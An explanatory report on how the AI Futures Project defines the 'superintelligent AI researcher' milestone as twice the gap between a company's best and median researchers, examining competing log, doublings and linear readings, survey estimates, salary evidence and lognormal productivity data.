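# Defining the superintelligent AI researcher by the gap between top and median human researchers

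## The milestone and the forecasts that use it

A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is an AI that exceeds the best human AI researcher at a leading AI company by twice the gap between that researcher and the company's median one. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, created the definition because anyone forecasting how fast AI could improve itself needs a milestone for AI that is "vastly better" than every human researcher. Forecasters can't model that milestone or estimate its date without specifying how much better the AI must be.

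The definition dates from April 2025, when Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, the story of a fictional American company that automates its coding, then its research, and reaches superintelligence about a year later. They wrote that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague" and tried to be as concrete and quantitative as they could, though this meant depicting only one of many possible futures. The double gap likewise gives the phrase "superintelligent AI researcher" a quantitative definition.

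### A software intelligence explosion

Forecasters commonly split AI progress into hardware, the amount of computing power ("compute") that goes into an AI, and software, the algorithms and data that turn compute into ability. A software intelligence explosion would be a vast improvement in AI over months or a few years that comes mostly from software. An AI that does research would improve the software, the improved software would yield a better AI researcher, and the cycle would repeat. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, concentrates on this possibility because the feedback loop is fast. A company can put a better algorithm into its next training run almost at once, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production.

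Diminishing returns have the opposite effect, because researchers find the easy ideas first. If the AIs improve faster than the ideas get harder, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last. If not, progress slows and the company has to wait for more chips. To predict which will happen, a modeller has to state how good the AI researcher is at each stage, which requires a scale of ability with defined milestones.

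Kokotajlo and Lifland chose four:

- Superhuman coder (SC): an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and in many copies.
- Superhuman AI researcher (SAR): an AI that does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, again faster and in many copies.
- Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR): an AI above the best human AI researcher by twice the top-to-median gap.
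- Artificial superintelligence (ASI): an AI above the best human professional by a similar double gap, at every cognitive task.

To have an SC, the company must be able to use 5% of its compute to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing its tasks thirty times faster than the company's top coder would. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland put this more simply, saying that the company should be indifferent between having the SC and having thirty copies of every human coder, all sped up thirtyfold. The SAR and the SIAR must meet the same requirements for speed and numbers, so they differ only in the quality of their research. A measure of human research quality could therefore serve as the unit.

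With an SC, people still choose the experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland picture elite human scientists directing large teams of AI agents that carry out the scientists' ideas. Since coding is part of research, the SC cannot arrive after the SAR, but the two may arrive together. The forecast gave a 15% chance that the first SC would already be a SAR or very close to one.

### The quantities in the forecasts

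Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results, as distinct from skill at coding the experiments. Suppose two researchers each get a week on the same machines. One tries five small variations on a familiar method, while the other runs a single experiment that shows the method cannot work at large scale. Their code may be equally good, but the second researcher's week was worth far more. Lifland told AXRP that the group's later model treats taste as a multiplier, so someone with five times better taste gets five times the value from the same experiment compute. He expects taste, more than coding, to drive any very fast intelligence explosion. A company with unlimited instant coding would still have to wait for its experiments to run, and he recalled that the model caps the speed-up from coding alone at roughly fifteenfold.

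The new tests of AI research taste do not yet agree. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, a model scores research proposals, and the testers check which of two proposals it scores higher. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the benchmark's preferences 60% of the time. Random guessing would match them 50% of the time, and Anthropic estimates 77% for its own researchers. On 74 pairs of proposals that answered different prompts, the model reached 69%. By contrast, in the August forecast update *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Halstead cites preliminary work by P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 performed as well as expert humans. That work used tasks with verifiable answers, which may be easier for an AI.

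The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than with human researchers alone. If a company would need five weeks without AI to make the progress it now makes in one, the multiplier is 5. The group now calls this AI R&D uplift. It compares two teams that start from the same point, and mixing up starting points leads to errors. Lifland gives the example of an AI with a millionfold multiplier in a laboratory whose algorithms are already almost perfect. The AI would make hardly any progress there, though it would greatly speed up progress in a laboratory of today. The group's first model of progress toward the SC contained a version of this mistake, because it assumed that a steady twofold uplift would permanently double the growth of software efficiency, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

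Human-only time is how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume a fixed number of researchers, a fixed supply of hardware, and no training run larger than the one that produced the SC. They then divide this time by the multiplier. In Lifland's illustration, if people alone would need three years to get from the SC to the SAR, and the SC makes progress five times faster, the step takes about seven months. The actual simulation raises the multiplier gradually between the two milestones, which shortens the wait further.

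Estimating how long humans would need to get from the SAR to the SIAR requires knowing how far apart the two are, so a forecast has to specify how much better "vastly better" is. Even with that distance fixed, the estimate is uncertain. Lifland called this human-only time the biggest weakness of the 2025 method, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about it.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a company finds an algorithm that reaches the same ability with a third of the computation, its effective compute triples without any new chips. The forecasters use effective compute to measure hardware and software progress on a single scale, and in the later model an AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows.

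### The statistics behind the gap

In a ranking of 101 researchers from worst to best, the median researcher is the 51st, with 50 on each side. A researcher at the 90th percentile is better than 90% of the group. Forecasts also use percentiles for dates and durations. An "80% interval" in these publications runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th.

A ranking shows that the best researcher is better than the runner-up, but not by how much. One solution is to assume that the trait follows a bell curve and measure the gap in standard deviations (SDs), the unit of a bell curve's spread. About 84% of people then fall below a point one SD above the median, about 97.7% below two SDs, and about 99.9% below three. The same curve can be used to convert a rank into a number of SDs, and the newer version of the SIAR definition relies on this conversion.

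The older version measures distance on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. The distance from 1 to 3 is the same as from 3 to 9, because each step multiplies by three. Going twice as far therefore means multiplying by nine. A reader who assumes "twice the gap" refers to an ordinary linear scale will picture a much less capable AI than the forecasters do.

A lognormal distribution combines the two ideas. The logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, so each SD multiplies the quantity by the same factor. If one SD multiplies the value of a person's research by 1.5, someone two SDs above the median produces 2.25 times the median value, and someone one SD below produces two thirds of it. The distribution therefore extends much further above the median than below it.

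Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same shape for durations. If the first SC is not already a SAR, their human-only time for going from SC to SAR has a median of 4 years and an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years. The interval is nearly symmetric in ratios, though not in years, since 4 is about 2.7 times 1.5 and 10 is 2.5 times 4.

Because of long tails of this kind, subtracting one of the group's median dates from another does not give the median time between the two milestones. Lifland told AXRP that his median date for general expert-level AI was about three years after his median date for automated coding, yet his median for the time between the two was only about 1.25 years.

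### Whose definition it is, and its standing in 2026

The double gap is one group's convention. It carried over into the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), a rebuilt forecast that changed much else. The new model starts from the automated coder (AC), which only has to replace a company's whole human coding staff, without thirtyfold requirements for speed or numbers. The SAR no longer has those requirements either, and now has to match a project staffed entirely with researchers as good as its best one. The group also added top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The SIAR is still defined by twice the gap, but the gap is now measured in SDs instead of logarithms of skill. ASI also keeps the multiple of two, now applied to "virtually all" tasks. The group describes the model's step from skill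 at AI research to skill at everything as very rough.

Other forecasters use different measures. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Houlden convert improvements in AI into an equivalent number of extra researchers working in parallel. The AI Futures Project considers that a much less natural unit than research taste, though no fact about AI settles the choice. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, describes two further proxies for the automation of AI research. One extrapolates effective compute to a level that somebody judges sufficient for an automated researcher; the other tracks the length of task an AI can complete, measured by a skilled human's working time. Epoch AI objects that the compute proxy requires going on "vibes" to say how much compute would match the world's top researchers. The top-to-median gap at least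 bases the threshold on people one could in principle measure.

During 2026 the group gave its headline dates for other milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) led with the AC, which it described as the point where a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the same post, Kokotajlo (2026) gave new medians for the AC and for TED-AI. The announcement of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July as a recommendation, not a prediction, uses only the term "superintelligence", which governments in the story delay from 2030 to 2040. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues gave forecasts for the AC, TED-AI and ASI.

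In the AXRP interview, recorded early in the year and published in August, Lifland explained the 2025 ladder and described the SIAR as an AI much better than the best human at research taste. He didn't give a multiple for the SIAR, but he said that for superintelligence (ASI) the gap between the AI and the best human must be twice the gap between the best human and the median one. So the multiple of two is still in use, mostly in the definition of ASI, and the December 2025 wording is the latest full definition of the SIAR.

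In November attention moved from the SIAR to the SAR, probably because the call for a pause in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) rests on the SAR, the point at which a company could do without its human researchers. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Even in their most aggressive model forecast three months earlier, that pace had less than a 4% chance. They all now expect the SAR in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

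The same update shows where current systems might fall on the scale. Among the simulations that fit METR's estimate, the typical run has AI research taste matching a median human researcher's in September 2026. By the group's definitions, that is one top-to-median gap below the SAR and three below the SIAR.

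## What twice the gap means in the original definition

How much an AI improves by moving up two top-to-median gaps depends on the scale used to measure them. In their April 2025 definition, Kokotajlo and Lifland rate the researchers at a leading AI company by the value of their labour, ignoring the limits that scarce compute puts on their output, and double the gap between the best and the median. But they explain "2x" in two ways, which describe different AIs for almost every size of gap.

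### Skill as the value of labour

Kokotajlo and Lifland measure skill on "applicable cognitive tasks" rather than overall productivity, because productivity also depends on the computers that run the experiments. Suppose a top researcher designs an experiment in a morning and a median colleague needs three days. If both then wait two weeks for the cluster to run it, their monthly output will differ much less than their skill.

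The difference is very large at the scale of a whole company. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies about a scenario in which 30 digital copies replace each employee, each with the same skills and 30 times the thinking speed, giving the company 900 times as much cognitive labour. The study's main conclusion was that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite five answers to the same scenario, which put overall AI progress at between 1.5 and 20 times its current pace. If they had defined the SIAR by output, the threshold would have depended on how many chips the company owned.

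Kokotajlo and Lifland later use numbers that don't quite fit this clause. The numbers come from a small survey that asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the comparison as having a fixed compute budget, so the answers include the effects of bottlenecks that their definition excludes. The gap in labour value is therefore probably wider than the gap in research speed that the survey measured.

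### The company as the comparison group

The best and median researchers in this definition work at the same company, which in the scenario is the fictional OpenBrain. For ASI, Kokotajlo and Lifland instead use the median professional of a whole field. Frontier companies hire very selectively, and the two guess that the median researcher at such a company has at least three times the research taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly ten times. A gap measured from the worldwide median would therefore be much wider, and an AI two such gaps above the best human would be far more capable than this definition requires.

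The short version of the definition compares AIs instead of people, and sets the gap from SAR to SIAR at twice the gap from an "automated median researcher" to a SAR. The two versions agree if the automated median researcher runs at the same speed and in the same numbers as the SAR, because the gap between those two AIs is then only the difference in quality between the median human and the best one.

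### Logarithms, doublings and plain differences

Let g be the number of median researchers that the best researcher is worth. Kokotajlo and Lifland first say that the AI's lead over the best researcher is "2 doublings more" than that researcher's lead over the median. They then restate this in parentheses as a difference "2x greater in log space", using "i.e." as if the two were equivalent.

In the log reading, the gap is measured on a logarithmic scale. The best researcher is a factor of g above the median, and doubling that gap means multiplying by g twice, so the AI is worth g × g, or g², top researchers.

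On the doublings reading, the AI's lead over the best researcher is two doublings larger than the best researcher's lead over the median. The best researcher's lead is a factor of g, and two more doublings multiply that by 4, so the AI is worth 4g top researchers. If g is 4, for example, the best researcher is two doublings above the median, and the AI is four doublings above the best.

The linear reading, which a newcomer would probably try first, uses ordinary subtraction. The best researcher exceeds the median by g − 1 medians, so the AI exceeds the best by 2(g − 1) medians. Its total value is 3g − 2 medians, or 3 − 2/g top researchers.

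The table shows how many top researchers a SIAR is worth for three values of g. Two are the survey's median answers, 3.25 for research taste alone and 6.25 for overall research ability. The third is 4, which Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed for research ability as a whole before they saw the answers. The nine results are this report's own calculations from the published inputs; Kokotajlo and Lifland work out only one of them, the square of 3.25.

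| Top researcher's value in medians (g) | Log reading (g²) | Doublings reading (4g) | Linear reading (3 − 2/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.25 | 10.6 | 13 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 2.5 |
| 6.25 | 39 | 25 | 2.7 |

The log and doublings readings agree only when g² = 4g, at g = 4. Below that, the doublings reading sets the higher bar, and above it the log reading does. The forecasters had also guessed, before the survey, that g was 4. Someone with a fourfold gap in mind could write "2 doublings more" and "2x greater in log space" in the same sentence, and both would be correct. But the forecast contains no evidence that the wording arose this way, and the agreement may be a coincidence.

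Besides changing the size of the answer, the doublings reading makes the multiple vary with g instead of fixing it at two. Two doublings are about 1.2 gaps when g is 3.25 and about 0.8 of a gap when g is 6.25, so the AI would stand 2.2 gaps above the best researcher in the first case and 1.8 in the second. Only the log reading keeps the AI exactly two gaps above the best researcher whatever the size of the gap, as the short version of the definition requires.

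A drawback of the log reading is that it squares any error in g. If the true gap is 10% wider than the survey estimate, the SIAR has to be 21% better. Squaring also makes the threshold sensitive to hiring. Suppose the best researcher is worth four median researchers, so a SIAR must be worth 16 top researchers. If the company then hires well and its median researcher becomes 25% better while its best stays the same, the best is worth only 3.2 median researchers. The threshold falls to about 10 top researchers, even though the AI hasn't improved.

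If everyone at a company were equally good, g would be 1 and a SIAR would be no better than the people it worked with. Under the doublings reading, a SIAR would still have to be four times better than the staff. That counts in the reading's favour as a definition of "vastly better", but it comes from a fixed bonus unrelated to how much human researchers differ.

### Why the scale is logarithmic

Kokotajlo and Lifland reject the linear reading in a footnote, saying that the definition should use the logarithm of labour because labour itself "would fit the distribution of AI researcher abilities worse". They show no fitted curve, but a simple check supports them. A bell curve is symmetrical, so the worst researcher should be about as far below the median as the best is above it. With g at 3.25, the best researcher is 2.25 medians above the median on an ordinary scale. The worst would then be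 worth 1 − 2.25, or −1.25 medians, and so would destroy more value than a median colleague creates. On a logarithmic scale, the worst would be worth 1/3.25, or about 0.3 medians, and a company might still employ such a researcher.

The lognormal curve doesn't fit the bottom of the range well either. Based on salaries, Kokotajlo and Lifland think the lowest-ranked researcher is much closer to the median than the best one is, probably because companies try not to hire anyone below a certain standard. They left this out for lack of time. The omission has little effect on the SIAR definition, which uses only the upper half of the range.

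The linear reading also fails to describe superintelligence. It makes the AI worth 3 − 2/g of the best researchers, which stays below 3 however large g becomes. If the best researcher were worth a hundred median researchers, the AI would be worth just under three of the best. A company could get roughly that much extra labour by hiring a few more top researchers, if it could find them.

### The reading behind the forecast's numbers

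Calculations later in the same forecast show that Kokotajlo and Lifland intended the log reading. To estimate how much faster a SIAR would make AI research than a SAR, they multiply two jumps of 3.25, which gives about 10 and raises their progress multiplier from 25 to 250. The doublings reading would have given 13. Elsewhere they describe the SIAR as "roughly 10x better than SAR", which also fits the log reading with the taste-only gap.

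Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same reading to estimate human-only time. In their model, each doubling of the total research labour ever spent on AI algorithms multiplies the value of the AIs' labour by a fixed factor, so two equal ratios take twice as many doublings as one. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an outside critique of the forecast, restates this as "twice as many 'cumulative effort doublings'", but it measures the earlier stretch from the median researcher to the superhuman coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure from the median researcher to the SAR. The difference matters because the top-to-median gap ends at the best researcher, not the best coder.

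The wording for ASI is even looser. Kokotajlo and Lifland call it an AI that is "2x better" relative to the best professional than the best professional is relative to the median. Taken literally, this doubles a ratio, so if the best professional is 3.25 times as good as the median, the AI is 6.5 times as good as the best. But when they estimate the time needed to reach ASI, they count "2 (median->best jumps)" above the best human, which again measures the gap on a log scale. So "2 doublings more" looks like a wording mistake rather than a second definition. In the December 2025 restatement, the AI Futures Project dropped both phrases and counted standard deviations.

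Unlike the doublings reading, the log reading also picks out the same AI whether the gap is measured in labour or in research speed, provided that speed rises as a fixed power of labour value. Suppose, for example, that limited compute makes speed rise only with the square root of labour value. If the best researchers make a company 3.25 times faster, their labour must then be worth 10.6 times the median's. Twice that gap makes the AI worth 10.6², or about 112, top researchers, and taking the square root gives 10.6 times the speed. Squaring 3.25 directly gives the same result. The doublings reading gives 6.5 times the speed when applied to labour and 13 times when applied to speed. (These figures are also this report's own calculations.) In a footnote to their model of research progress, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that counting labour directly would leave the picture "roughly the same".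 With the log reading and a fixed power, the choice of AI would be exactly the same, but the "10.6 top researchers" in the table would become 112.

The choice of which gap to double creates more uncertainty than the choice between the log and doublings readings. The definition refers to researchers' skill on the relevant cognitive tasks, which seems to cover the whole job and would imply a gap of 6.25. The calculations use 3.25, on the argument that once AIs exceed the SAR, progress may depend mostly on taste and hardly at all on engineering. On the log reading, the SIAR is worth 39 top researchers with the wider gap and 10.6 with the narrower one, a nearly fourfold difference. Switching to the doublings reading changes the result by a factor of about 1.2 for the narrower gap and 1.6 for the wider one.

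### Thirty times the speed and thirty times the numbers

The 2025 SIAR must also meet the thirtyfold requirements for speed and numbers, with speed measured against the best human researcher. An AI that meets the requirement for research quality does not qualify if it works only ten times as fast as that researcher.

Speed here means how long an agent takes to complete a task, so an AI that thinks no faster than a person could qualify by wasting far fewer steps. Kokotajlo and Lifland exclude the time an experiment spends running. If the best researcher needs 30 hours to plan an experiment and write it up, the agent has one hour to do both, but a training run that takes a week for the researcher can also take a week for the agent. An agent may also consist of several copies of the model working at once, for instance all attempting the same task so that the company can keep the best result.

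Kokotajlo and Lifland worked out what this would look like for a SAR in 2027. OpenBrain would own the equivalent of 10 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, and use 5% of that capacity for automated research. It could then run 200,000 copies of the model, which they count as 50,000 agents working at 30 times the pace of the best humans. They estimate that this is about 30 times as many agents as the company's projected number of human researchers, which implies a human staff of roughly 1,700. They base the human headcount on 2025 projections that ignore automation. Otherwise a company could reach the milestone sooner by firing the people its AI had replaced, because it would then need fewer agents.

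Every one of those agents has to be as good as the best researcher. Lifland's simpler account on AXRP, in which a workforce is copied 30 times and sped up 30 times, omits this condition, because copies of a staff with mixed abilities would be just as mixed. Kokotajlo and Lifland also require the AI to be broad enough to match, on average, other top researchers whose skills complement those of the best one, so an AI that reproduced only the best researcher's specialty would not qualify.

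Speed and numbers add much more labour than quality does. Together they multiply the work of the human staff by 900, while the step from SAR to SIAR multiplies it by 10.6 on the log reading with the taste-only gap. But the SAR already meets the 900-fold condition, so the distance between the two milestones depends only on g, the gap between a company's best researcher and its median one. Any estimate of that distance therefore depends on how well g can be measured.

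## Why this gap was chosen and how large it is

Lifland told AXRP that people at AI companies "at least have some amount of intuition about" how much research taste varies between their median and best colleagues. He was explaining how the group estimates a parameter in its newer model, not defending the definition of the SIAR, but both use the same gap, so his point is also a reason to define the SIAR this way. Someone who has spent three years at a frontier company has watched typical colleagues and a few stars work on similar problems with similar tools, and can guess how much more the stars achieve. Nobody has watched an AI that is vastly better than the stars, but if forecasters define that AI as two further gaps of the same size, they can at least ask people how big one gap is.

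The other reasons are inferences from the 2025 forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland needed numbers that somebody could supply, and they had begun asking acquaintances about this gap in November 2024, five months before they published. They had no comparable way to ask about human-only time. The forecast also depends on how much faster research goes when the researchers get better, and their survey measured people's estimates of almost exactly that. Converting a score on a benchmark or an intelligence test into research speed would require a further guess.

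The gap also makes the arithmetic simple, because the forecasters can add up equal steps on a lognormal curve. The curve is only the starting assumption of what they call a simplified model.

Testing researchers would be better than asking about them, but Epoch AI knows of no good way to quantify a researcher's quality (*The economics of superstar AI researchers*, 2026). The best attempts, such as METR's RE-Bench, use small isolated tasks like fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model. Real projects involve millions of lines of code, unclear goals and a lot of coordination between people. For now, estimates of the gap rely on insiders' opinions, plus some indirect evidence from pay and from studies of other professions.

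### A single company as the comparison group

Using one company's staff helps because the people answering know the people they are comparing, and because this is the group whose work the AI would take over. But a company chooses its staff, and its choices affect the gap.

Suppose 100,000 people do AI research, their taste follows a lognormal curve, and one company hires the best 1,000. Its weakest researcher is at the 99th percentile worldwide, its median at the 99.5th, and its best at the 99.999th, which are 2.33, 2.58 and 4.26 SDs above the world median on the bell curve. The company's best researcher is therefore about 1.7 SDs above its median one, while its worst is only a quarter of an SD below. (This calculation and the unattributed ones below are this report's own.) Such a hiring cutoff would explain the lopsided salaries that Kokotajlo and Lifland noticed, but it also means that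 the staff's abilities as a whole can't be lognormal, because the staff come only from the tail of a larger curve.

The example also allows a rough check on their guess that a frontier company's median researcher has 3 to 10 times the taste of the worldwide median. If 2.58 SDs multiply taste by 3, the 1.7 SDs between the company's median and its best researcher multiply it by about 2.1. If 2.58 SDs multiply taste by 10, the company's gap is about 4.5. The survey's answer for taste, 3.25, is between these. That is mildly reassuring, but the guess and the survey answer both come from the same two forecasters and their acquaintances, and the example assumes that a company hires exactly the best thousand people, which no company does.

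If the gap is measured from the worldwide median, the best frontier researcher would be worth about 10 to 33 typical researchers in taste, and an AI two such gaps above the best researcher would be worth between 95 and about 1,000 of the best. If the gap is measured from the company's own median, the AI would be worth 10.6 of the best. Neither baseline is the correct one, but readers can't tell from the phrase "vastly better than the best human" that how much better the AI must be depends so heavily on who the median person is.

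The gap also grows with the number of staff, because the best of a large group is usually better than the best of a small one. In the December 2025 model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, roughly the best of 1,000, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. On the same curve, the best of 100 would have 2.7 times the median's taste, and the best of the 1,700 or so people projected for OpenBrain would have about 4 times. An AI two gaps above the best researcher would then have 7 times that researcher's taste at a company of 100 and 16 times at OpenBrain, even if both companies hired from the same pool to the same standard.

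Losing the top researcher changes the threshold, as hiring well does. If a researcher worth 3.25 median colleagues leaves and the next best is worth 2.75, the threshold for a SIAR falls from 34 median colleagues to 21. An AI that fell short of the old threshold could then count as a SIAR without having improved.

For the progress multiplier, as for the number of agents, Kokotajlo and Lifland use a projected human staff so that layoffs can't change the result. They call this the least bad solution they have found. Someone could similarly tie the SIAR's baseline to a fixed group, such as the staff of a named company in 2025. In its later definition of ASI, the AI Futures Project standardised the population by imagining that everyone who took the American college entrance exam had trained for the job. But for the SIAR it kept the AI company's own researchers.

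### The survey of eight

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked their question about all-best and all-median companies to eight friends who worked or had worked as researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The forecast relies on the median answers, which were 6.25 for overall research ability and 3.25 for taste alone.

The forecast also gives the overall figure as "~6.5x" and as approximately 6. On the log reading of the definition, the three figures put the SIAR at 42, 39 and 36 top researchers, so the inconsistency is small next to the other uncertainties.

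If the two skills multiply together, dividing 6.25 by 3.25 leaves a factor of about 1.9 for engineering and everything else besides taste. By this estimate, taste accounts for nearly two thirds of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The estimate is only approximate, because it divides the median of one set of answers by the median of another, and the result may not match what any respondent believed.

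The median of eight answers is the midpoint of the middle two, so a median of 6.25 could come from 5 and 7.5, or from 2.5 and 10. If the eight were a random sample of frontier researchers, there would be about a 93% chance that the median view of all such researchers lay between the second-lowest and second-highest answers. The forecast lists the individual answers to a similar poll about compute but only the medians for this one, so readers can't tell how wide that range is.

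Another part of the forecast does give a sense of the uncertainty. To estimate the effect of a SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland needed to know how much a real company, with its mix of abilities, would speed up if everyone became as good as the best. They assumed it would get half the speed-up, on a logarithmic scale, that the survey found for going from all median to all best. That is a speed-up of 2.5, the square root of 6.25, and they gave it a 90% interval of 1.25 to 5. If all of that uncertainty comes from the gap itself, squaring the interval means the gap could be anywhere from 1.6 to 25, and the SIAR could be equivalent to anywhere from 2.4 to 625 top researchers.

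The assumption of a half is also odd because it implies that a real staff is worth 2.5 times a staff made up entirely of median researchers. If ability is lognormal and the best of 1,000 people is worth 6.25 medians, the average person is worth only about 1.2 medians. The real staff can then be worth 2.5 times as much only if its best people contribute far more than their own work, presumably by choosing the direction for everybody else. That seems plausible. A company with nobody better than its median has lost its leaders as well as its most productive individuals, so the survey respondents may have been estimating the value of good leadership along with individual skill.

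The group later collected answers from 12 people, which were mostly useful for testing whether equal steps in rank multiply taste by equal factors. The newer model puts a researcher at the 99.9th percentile at 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, compared with the earlier figure of 3.25. On the newer model's curve, the best of about 370 researchers has 3.25 times the median's taste, so the two figures would agree for a company of that size. The newer figure is therefore a modest revision at most, and the group has used a gap in taste of between 3 and 4 throughout.

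### What the survey question measures

Because the survey held compute fixed, its answers probably understate the gap in skill. Replacing everyone at once probably lowers them further, because a thousand researchers as good as the best would often have the same good ideas. Epoch AI describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty that treats research like picking apples. Each researcher searches independently and finds new ideas at a rate proportional to how many are left, so the value of adding another researcher of the same quality falls exponentially. A single star could then outperform ordinary colleagues by a much larger factor than an all-star company outperforms an ordinary one. The value of leadership has the opposite effect, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

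Asking "how much faster" can also lead respondents to confuse speed with value. In a survey about how people use AI, METR (2026) separates gains in speed, meaning how long tasks take, from gains in value, meaning whatever employees, their teams or their leaders would find valuable. Estimates of speed can be too high when people count extra tasks they would not otherwise have done, and too low when a tool makes more valuable work possible. A respondent comparing colleagues could make a similar mistake by picturing how quickly the best researcher finishes tasks and overlooking the bad projects that researcher refused to start. Since avoiding bad projects is a large part of taste, this would make the gap look smaller than it is.

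The forecasters also chose respondents they knew. Small samples are normal in this field, and two earlier interview studies on automating AI research had eight and five participants. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, invited 182 researchers to get 25 interviews. They searched the literature and conference workshops for candidates, and found the last ten through personal connections and recommendations. Even with this broader recruitment, they found a clear split, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. They did not ask about the gap between colleagues. But if people's workplaces affect their views on an intelligence explosion, friendship with two people who forecast one may too. Eight friends might share the forecasters' belief that a few exceptional people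 drive progress, or might have helped them form it.

Luck also affects how good researchers appear to be. Two researchers with equally good taste may each spend a year on a promising method, and if only one method works, colleagues will remember the researcher who chose it as the better one. Nobody knows how much luck contributes, but suppose it accounts for 30% of the variation in how good researchers appear to be, measured on a logarithmic scale. Someone who appears to be worth 3.25 median researchers would then really be worth about 2.3 on average. The company's truly best researcher may be a less lucky colleague, so the real gap would be a little larger, about 2.7. With two gaps of that size, the SIAR would be worth about 7 top researchers instead of 10.6.

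The answers also date from late 2024, when researchers did much more of their work without AI than they do now. Epoch AI expects that as research turns into managing large numbers of AIs, people with deep research intuition and management experience will benefit more and more from them. If so, the same question asked today would give a larger number, but part of it would reflect skill at using AI, which helps little in predicting what an AI could do without people.

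### Evidence from pay

Kokotajlo and Lifland also point to salaries. Companies pay their top researchers enormous sums, which they would have little reason to do if those researchers were only slightly better than their colleagues.

Epoch AI estimates that the best-known researchers at frontier companies earn more than $30 million a year, over ten times as much as most of their colleagues, who earn around $1 million. A postdoctoral researcher in AI earns about $50,000. These figures are rough, because the one for star researchers comes from news reports and the one for their colleagues comes from a website where employees report their own pay. Meta allegedly offered some OpenAI researchers packages of $100 million. If a tenfold gap in pay reflected a tenfold gap in skill, a SIAR would have to be worth 100 top researchers.

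But a tenfold gap in pay can come from a small gap in skill. The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect. It appears when one person's work can reach a very large market and several slightly worse people can't replace one slightly better one. At the 2012 London Olympics, Usain Bolt won the 100 metres by 0.12 seconds, and few people remember who came second. Pay gaps differ between occupations as the theory predicts. An American actor at the 90th percentile of pay earns 4.2 times the median for actors, while a truck driver at the same percentile earns only 1.4 times the median.

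AI research meets both conditions. A single improvement to a model can reach almost a billion users, and because compute is limited, a company can't make up for weaker ideas by hiring more people. Epoch AI imagines a company that can run ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher gets useful insights from three of them, while a very good one gets useful insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers adds little, because they end up with the same two insights. The company may therefore pay the star many times as much for one and a half times as many insights.

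This example also shows that the definition is ambiguous. The gap could mean how many median researchers it would take to replace the best one, in which case no number would be enough in this example. It could also mean how much more the best researcher gets from the same experiments, which is 1.5 here. The AI Futures Project's newer model uses the second meaning, defining the parameter as the ratio of the top researcher's value per selected experiment to the median researcher's. This ratio is easier to interpret, but pay is very weak evidence of its size.

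Companies also pay for things other than research skill. A researcher who moves to a rival brings knowledge of expensive experiments that the rival has not run, and many top researchers manage teams. A company that thinks it is racing for a prize worth trillions of dollars may pay a great deal for a tiny improvement in its chances. High pay therefore shows that companies believe differences between researchers matter, but it cannot be used to estimate how large they are.

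Pay can also understate differences in output. In 1957, the physicist William Shockley compared salaries with output in research laboratories and found that a researcher had to produce 30 to 50% more to earn 10% more. At that rate, a researcher paid ten times as much as a colleague would produce more than 500 times as much. Laboratories in the 1950s underpaid their most productive staff, and AI companies today may be overpaying theirs, so neither pay scale can be used to measure skill.

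### How unequal scientists are

In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), Shockley measured output by counting the publications of staff at large American laboratories, including Los Alamos and Brookhaven. Some people published at least fifty times as much as others. The publication rate was roughly lognormal, meaning that its logarithm followed a bell curve, and the forecasters assume the same for AI researchers. Because a bell curve is symmetrical, a fiftyfold difference between the top and the bottom puts the top at about seven times the median, close to the survey's 6.25.

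Shockley also suggested why the curve would have this shape. A scientist has to complete eight steps to publish a paper, including finding a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and writing the result up. If the chances of success at each step multiply, someone who is 50% better at every step publishes about 25 times as much. Multiplying many small factors tends to produce a lognormal distribution. The same reasoning fits AI research quite well, since a good idea achieves little if the researcher tests it badly or misreads the result. This reasoning is probably the best theoretical argument for the forecasters' choice of curve.

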